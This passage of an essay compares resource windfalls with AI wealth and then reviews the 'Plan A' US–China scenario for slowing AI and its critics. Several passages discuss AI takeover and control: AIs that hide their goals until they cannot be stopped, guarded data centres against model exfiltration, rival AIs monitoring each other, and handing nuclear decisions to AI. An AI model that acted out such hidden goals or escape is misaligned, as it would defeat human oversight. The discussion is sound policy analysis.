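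*Debt policy under constraints between Philip II, the Cortes and Genoese bankers* (Álvarez-Nogal and Chamley, 2012) describes a much stronger Cortes. Most long-term lenders relied on taxes that the cities collected themselves, and the Cortes set the total. Once interest on the debt reached that total, the king could no longer convert short-term loans into long-term ones. On this account, he stopped payments in 1575 to remove this ceiling, and a request for a moderate tax rise would have avoided the crisis. The Cortes held out for more than two years. Silver revenue varied so much that bonds backed by it sold at a discount.

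The timing also raises doubts about silver's role. The Cortes lost most of its power in the seventeenth century, when silver revenue was already falling. The wars and debts that silver had helped to pay for could have weakened the Cortes later, but that explanation involves more steps and is less certain than the idea that silver meant the king no longer needed his parliament.

The economic decline is clearer than its cause. *American treasure and the decline of Spain* (Charotti, Palma and Pereira dos Santos, 2022) compares Spain with a weighted mixture of European countries that had followed a similar path before 1500. Spain's income per person was about 40% higher than the mixture's by 1600 and 40% lower by 1750. The method can't separate the effect of silver from the effects of other things that happened only to Spain, such as its kings' long wars across Europe. The other countries also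 received American silver later, so the estimate is for the effect of getting it first.

An observer in 1600 would probably have concluded that Spain's institutions had withstood the windfall, because the Cortes still met and the country had been prosperous for a century. If AI made people rich while slowly weakening their control over it, they could make the same mistake and might have less than 150 years to discover it.

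### Spending the money before it arrives

Countries can also get into trouble before a windfall begins. An oil field typically takes six to eight years to develop, but a government can borrow against it as soon as the discovery is announced. Cust and Mihalyi (2017), in *Evidence for a Presource Curse?*, studied discoveries of at least 500 million barrels of oil, or the same amount of energy in gas. They compared the IMF's five-year growth forecasts with actual growth.

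Growth fell short of the forecast by 0.83 percentage points a year more after a giant discovery than at other times. In countries whose governments faced few legal or political limits in 1980, the difference was 1.35 points. Countries with stronger limits had no statistically significant shortfall. Cust and Mihalyi rated institutions as of 1980, before any of the discoveries in the study, so this is a better test of whether the order mattered than the comparison of 87 countries.

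Forecasters may simply have been too optimistic. Across all the countries, growth hardly changed after a discovery. In the group with weaker institutions, it fell by about 0.8 points a year, though the evidence for this is only moderately strong. Cust and Mihalyi argue that overoptimistic forecasters would have made the same mistake about every country, not just the badly governed ones. However, when they tested whether the shortfall against forecasts shrank steadily as their preferred institutional score rose, the result was not statistically significant. They also found no lasting effect on average growth after 15 years.

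Mozambique is their clearest example. Companies found huge gas fields there in 2009 and 2010, when the economy was growing by about 6.5% a year. The IMF expected growth of 7.8% a year between 2012 and 2016, but by 2016 it had fallen to 3.3%. An audit had uncovered large debts hidden outside the official budget, and the IMF suspended its support, according to an IMF article (2017). Ghana also asked the IMF for help a few years after finding oil.

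Optimistic forecasts may have made such borrowing easier. Cust and Mihalyi found that investors gave governments better credit ratings when the IMF raised its growth forecasts, even after allowing for past growth. They also cite research on Madagascar and São Tomé and Príncipe, where the hope of finding oil alone increased pressure for spending and weakened governance.

A government could make the same mistake with AI by cutting taxes now because it expects large AI revenues in five years. A tax cut of 3% of GDP a year would add debt of roughly 15% of GDP before interest if the money arrived on time, and roughly 30% if it arrived five years late.

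AI income is harder to predict than oil income in some ways. Geologists can estimate the size of an oil field, and the law usually makes clear which government can tax it. Nobody knows how large AI profits will be or where companies will report them. But AI companies already have paying customers, whereas Mozambique's gas had not yet been extracted.

The borrowers are also different, because private companies have made most of the commitments to build data centres. Their shareholders and lenders would bear the first losses if demand were lower than expected. The government would lose tax revenue and the economy might slow, but that is a different problem from having secretly borrowed more than the state can repay. The United States would also belong to the group of countries in which Cust and Mihalyi found no clear shortfall.

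Promising AI revenue before it arrives could nevertheless make AI harder to control. A government that had already promised the money to pensioners and bondholders would find it expensive to slow AI down, even if nobody had become richer yet. It would depend politically on the industry years before the industry paid it much tax.

### Limits of the comparison

Good institutions may be a sign of other advantages. All 15 countries above the 0.93 threshold were already rich, and most had well-educated populations and several industries besides natural resources. Any of these advantages could help a country handle a windfall, and a poor country would not gain them by copying Norway's laws.

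The individual cases are also few, and people choose them because they know how they ended. Britain found North Sea oil at about the same time as Norway, spent the revenue without creating a national fund, and remained a stable democracy. Indonesia had an institutional score of only 0.37 in the study of 87 countries, yet its income per person grew by 4.7% a year, faster than Norway's. Someone who started with these two countries could conclude that neither funds nor good institutions matter much. The broader comparisons are less vulnerable to this selection. They favour having good institutions before the windfall, but there is wide uncertainty about how good the institutions need to be.

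These places could also recover from their mistakes. Alaska spent its first $900 million and then voted for a fund. Nigeria returned to elected government in 1999. Spain took far longer to get a parliament that controlled the budget. In each case, the people who had mismanaged the money were replaced by others who could change the rules.

Silver wealth could make a king careless, but no resource in a past boom took over the government. AI might, because it could advise officials, write the budget and resist a later parliament that wanted to spend the money differently. Norway's rules limit how much politicians spend, and they depend on officials carrying out whatever parliament decides. A fund for AI wealth could copy those rules, but that condition would fail if people had lost control of the AI systems running the treasury.

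## A plan to have abundance before superintelligence

Governments could try to delay superintelligence until people are rich and know how to control it. The most detailed proposal is Plan A, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and four colleagues published in July 2026 as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, people become very rich in the 2030s, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

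The group recommends the deal, but it means its account of what would happen afterwards as a prediction. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview with Kokotajlo, the group puts the chance that something like Plan A happens at 5–20%. If it does happen, Kokotajlo still sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these figures imply a 4–17% chance that governments adopt such a plan and avoid catastrophe. Kokotajlo recommends it anyway because he thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if companies keep racing.

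### How the deal would work

Plan A has four principles:

- Buy time, by banning the very rapid progress that could follow once AI automates AI research.
- Open up research, by making companies publish how they train their models. Customers' conversations stay private.
- Spread AI widely, so that many companies in many countries reach the same level.
- Keep progress reversible, so that if the deal fails, the world returns to roughly the computing power it had before.

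Kokotajlo says it would be much better if AI companies automated other jobs first and "saved their own job for last". They are doing the opposite, as OpenAI's spending on AI for its own researchers suggests. Plan A would use a treaty to make them automate other jobs before AI research.

The two governments would enforce the treaty by controlling chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, so governments can decide who gets new ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the scenario, reports the group's estimate that customer records and the size of data centres would let governments find 98.5% of existing chips. The governments would move these chips to licensed data centres, where each side's inspectors could check what the other was doing. The monitoring devices don't exist yet but might take only a year or two to develop,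 and would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of a new data centre.

If AI research were open, the governments would know what to ban. Cotra (2026), in *Total research transparency would be nice*, describes this as letting everyone see whatever an AI researcher can see and run whatever experiments that researcher can run. If Chinese officials disliked something an American company was doing, they could object and negotiate a ban. Each country would still regulate its own companies.

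In the early 2030s both countries gradually raise a shared limit on how capable AI may be, and in the mid-2030s they stop at the level of the best human experts. In case these systems have the wrong goals, the plan relies on guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying a model out would take decades, and on AIs from rival companies and countries to watch for suspicious behaviour and report it to people. Meanwhile, millions or even billions of AI copies work on how to make superintelligence safe. If they don't succeed by 2040, the pause can continue.

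The group doesn't want to go much slower, because treaties tend to collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026. A country might also have hidden the 1.5% of chips that inspectors couldn't find. The group calculates that a secret project using those chips could produce a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade.

### An economy that doubles every year

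The scenario's main dates are:

| Year | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China make the deal |
| 2032–33 | Output grows by about 85% a year |
| 2033 | Every American starts to receive a "citizens' dividend" of $25,000 a year |
| 2035 | The dividend reaches $1.6 million |
| 2036–37 | Only 8% of Americans have paid work |
| 2040 | People hand some powers to AI, and superintelligence follows |

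Under the plan, governments limit growth to one doubling a year, because a small difference in growth rates could quickly make one country dominant. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and the Chinese economy by 100%, the American economy would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years. To enforce the limit, governments issue a fixed number of permits for new computing power. A company that wants to expand faster than its permits allow has to buy more from another company. Buteau explains in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast* that governments auction permits for chips and robots and pay the dividend out of the proceeds.

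The dividend figures are hard to interpret. They rise 64-fold in two years, but an economy that doubles every year only quadruples in that time. The government ties the dividend to computing power, and the group adjusts the dollar amounts for an extreme fall in prices, so $1.6 million doesn't show how much more housing or food a family could buy. The group's economic model gives a better idea. In it, world output and the average person's real wealth both grow about 200-fold during the 2030s.

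That requires average growth of 70% a year for ten years, more than four times the final growth rate in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. Like the AI Futures Project, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas expects very fast growth. Moll and Imas, who expect far slower growth themselves, quote him advising people to expect economic doublings in the 2030s.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who collected responses to the plan in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, also finds the growth figures too optimistic but thinks the plan would survive a much smaller boom. Its safety measures would, since people would still get ten more years to learn how to control AI, but the plan would be less likely to bring abundance before superintelligence. At 5% a year, output would rise by 63% between 2030 and 2040. Households would be better off, but without an enormous dividend to keep them patient, voters might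 see the deal mainly as a limit on an industry that had not yet made them rich. However, more of them would still have jobs.

### Why more chips would make a later failure faster

Plan A stops companies from using better algorithms to make AI dangerously capable, but lets them build far more chips. These chips make people rich, but they would also make AI improve much faster if the deal collapsed. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Davidson compares this to halting a fire at the city gates and then filling the city with dry wood.

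The group estimates that ten times more computing power would make an uncontrolled burst of AI progress about five times faster, so

speed-up = 5^(number of tenfold increases in computing power)

Suppose the burst would have taken a year in 2030. The table shows how long it would take if the deal collapsed later.

| Year of collapse | Computing power compared with 2030 | Speed-up | Length of the burst |
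|---|---|---|---|
| 2033 | 100 times | 25 times | 2 weeks |
| 2040 | 10,000 times | 625 times | 14 hours |

Nobody has observed anything like this, so the figure for 2040 is very uncertain. But even two weeks would leave a government little time to notice a problem and agree on what to do.

The plan would deter cheating through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in a country such as Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China would build its own in a country such as Canada. The chips would also need regular encrypted messages from the rival country to keep working. If one side cheated, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres without attacking its rival's territory.

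Davidson doubts that a government would carry out this threat. Nuclear deterrence works because neither side wants to start a fight that would destroy both. The same reluctance would weaken Plan A. If the United States cheated and China destroyed American data centres, China would expect to lose its own in return. China would also have to destroy American chip factories and robots, or the United States could rebuild quickly, so both countries would lose most of their physical economies.

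China would have another reason to hold back. Under the deal, it would have more than half as much computing power as the United States by 2040. If both sides destroyed everything within reach, only the chips they had stored since before the deal would remain, and China would have a tenth as much computing power as the United States. The cheater might also have already copied its best AI somewhere safe.

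Davidson suggests a possible fix, which is to let highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval if they detect cheating. This would make the threat more believable, but it would also give AI systems control over an act of war, when the aim is to keep humans in control of AI.

Whether the plan is worth this danger depends on how dangerous the race already is. Suppose the deal has a 50% chance of lasting, in which case the risk of an AI takeover is 2%, and a 50% chance of collapsing, which raises the risk to 60%. The total risk is then 31%. On these numbers, the plan makes sense for someone who, like Kokotajlo, puts the risk without a deal above 50%, but not for someone who puts it at 10%.

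Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall but leans towards limiting chips first and letting algorithms improve slowly. If this didn't work, governments could allow more chips later, whereas they would find it very hard to destroy data centres that were making everyone rich. The drawbacks are that better algorithms are easier to steal than data centres, and that AI improved through new algorithms may be harder to understand than AI that just uses more computing power. In the AI Futures Project's online discussion of the plan, one participant thought that tight limits on chips alone could provide an extra 15 to 30 years. Fewer chips would also slow growth, so people would probably have to wait longer for abundance in exchange for a safer pause.

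### Whether open research could backfire

Publishing research creates a similar problem. Companies would have to publish even the methods that governments considered too dangerous to use, so a cheater could start using them immediately. A reader in another discussion of *AI 2040* pointed out that governments can't withdraw knowledge once everyone has it, although the plan is supposed to keep progress reversible.

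Somebody might also discover a method so efficient that superintelligence could run on ordinary computers, where no inspector would look for it. One critic in the group's discussion therefore wanted to restrict AI research to people with security clearances, with the US and China each placing officials in the other's laboratories. But both governments would then know the method, and either could use it secretly. The group also replied that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI was safe. The group is open to stricter limits if enough people come to support them.

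A reader of Mowshowitz's survey raises a simpler objection, that millions of AIs as good as the best human experts could not work for years without producing superintelligence. The treaty would have to stop the AIs from using much of what they discovered, and companies would be tempted to allow just one more improvement.

### Most jobs would disappear before AI was safe

In the scenario, only 8% of Americans have paid work by 2036–37, at least three years before anyone knows how to make superintelligence safe. During those years, almost nobody could pressure the government by striking. Most people would live on a dividend funded by permit sales. Like oil revenue, this money would come from a small number of companies.

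Kokotajlo warns that governments may have less reason to care about people who are "just mouths to feed". The plan is meant to protect people's political power in other ways. Many companies would sell equally good AI, so none of them could control the market. They would also have to publish the values they trained into it, making it harder for them to sway elections secretly. The group hopes that AI forecasters with good records will help voters judge politicians' promises.

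These measures could make votes more effective, but they don't replace the power to strike. In the scenario, workers have only a few years to use that power to secure a lasting right to the dividend.

Dependence on AI would also make the fourth principle harder to follow, because by 2036, shutting down the new data centres would cut off most people's income and stop the factories that supplied them.

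In 2040 people would deliberately give up some control. Astral Codex Ten says elected politicians would still run the country day to day, but AI would control things like nuclear missiles and could refuse an order to launch them. If nobody could overrule or replace that AI, people would have lost control of some of the most important decisions. So under the plan, abundance would come before a partial loss of control, and people would be giving that control to an AI they had good reason to trust. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) objects to letting AI take charge like this, but considers every alternative he knows of at least as bad, except not building superintelligence.

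### Whether the United States and China would agree

The United States would have to give up most of its lead. In the group's figures, it has about ten times as much computing power as China before the deal but less than twice as much by 2040. China would also be able to read all its research. Davidson worries that this could help China win a later race and leave the world under one dictator. Yet even these terms might not satisfy China, because they leave the United States ahead, and Mowshowitz's survey includes commentators who expect China to reject any deal that does so.

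Kokotajlo points out that the leading country has accepted limits before, in nuclear treaties. He also thinks countries have more reason to limit AI than nuclear weapons, because a country's own AI might turn on it. In interview highlights from Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he compares the deal to the American-Soviet alliance in the Second World War, when officials from the two countries constantly planned together while Soviet spies were stealing atomic bomb secrets. But the two countries had a common enemy that was plainly trying to conquer them. Officials who doubt that AI could take over would have no such reason to cooperate.

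Since publishing the plan, Kokotajlo has come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. Much of China's progress builds on American work, so slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones to some extent. Congress could begin without China's agreement, for example by requiring AI companies to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers and only 20% for research. That rule would encourage companies to use AI for their customers' work before their own research.

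### Stopping or racing instead

The group also sketches a complete halt, called Plan S, which it says "might even be better" than Plan A. It recommends Plan A mainly because it expects a halt to be harder to agree on and less likely to last. Living standards could still rise during a halt. Kokotajlo thinks that even if nobody improved today's AI any further, it would change society over 20 years about as much as the internet did.

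Soares, who co-wrote the case that superintelligence would kill everyone, prefers the halt. He expects people and AIs working together on safety to reach the wrong answers, but thinks trying Plan A might produce evidence that persuades governments to stop. But in the group's version of the halt, chip factories keep expanding slowly, so a race that began decades later could be much faster than one today. A reader suggested shrinking the factories instead and banning research into better chips.

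If governments don't agree on anything, companies might still use a short lead to work on safety. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, describes companies that care about safety pausing together for as long as they are ahead of their rivals, perhaps two or six months, then releasing superintelligence at the last moment. Alexander thinks people should work for a global pause but also prepare for this in case they don't get one. Kokotajlo thinks three months is nowhere near enough. A pause that short also wouldn't give most people time to become much richer, so this approach would give up on having abundance first.

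Others think no government should slow AI down. The economist Maxwell Tabarrok argues that customers want AI they can control, so companies will keep making it safer as they make it more capable. The technology writer Ramez Naam calls the plan's controls on computing "a recipe for authoritarianism". Tabarrok's argument works best for faults that customers notice. They would have no reason to avoid an AI that worked well and hid its goals until no one could stop it.

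Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, points out that most of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become. If it remains an ordinary technology, Plan A would restrict people's freedom for little benefit. If superintelligence is a few years away, doing nothing may be more naive than trusting China to keep a deal. Buterin suggests the two sides of the debate agree now on events that would make both take a slowdown seriously, such as unemployment above 25% or a terrible pandemic. Mowshowitz likes the idea but doubts anyone would keep such an agreement, because AI companies have already passed many of the points at which people once said they would stop.
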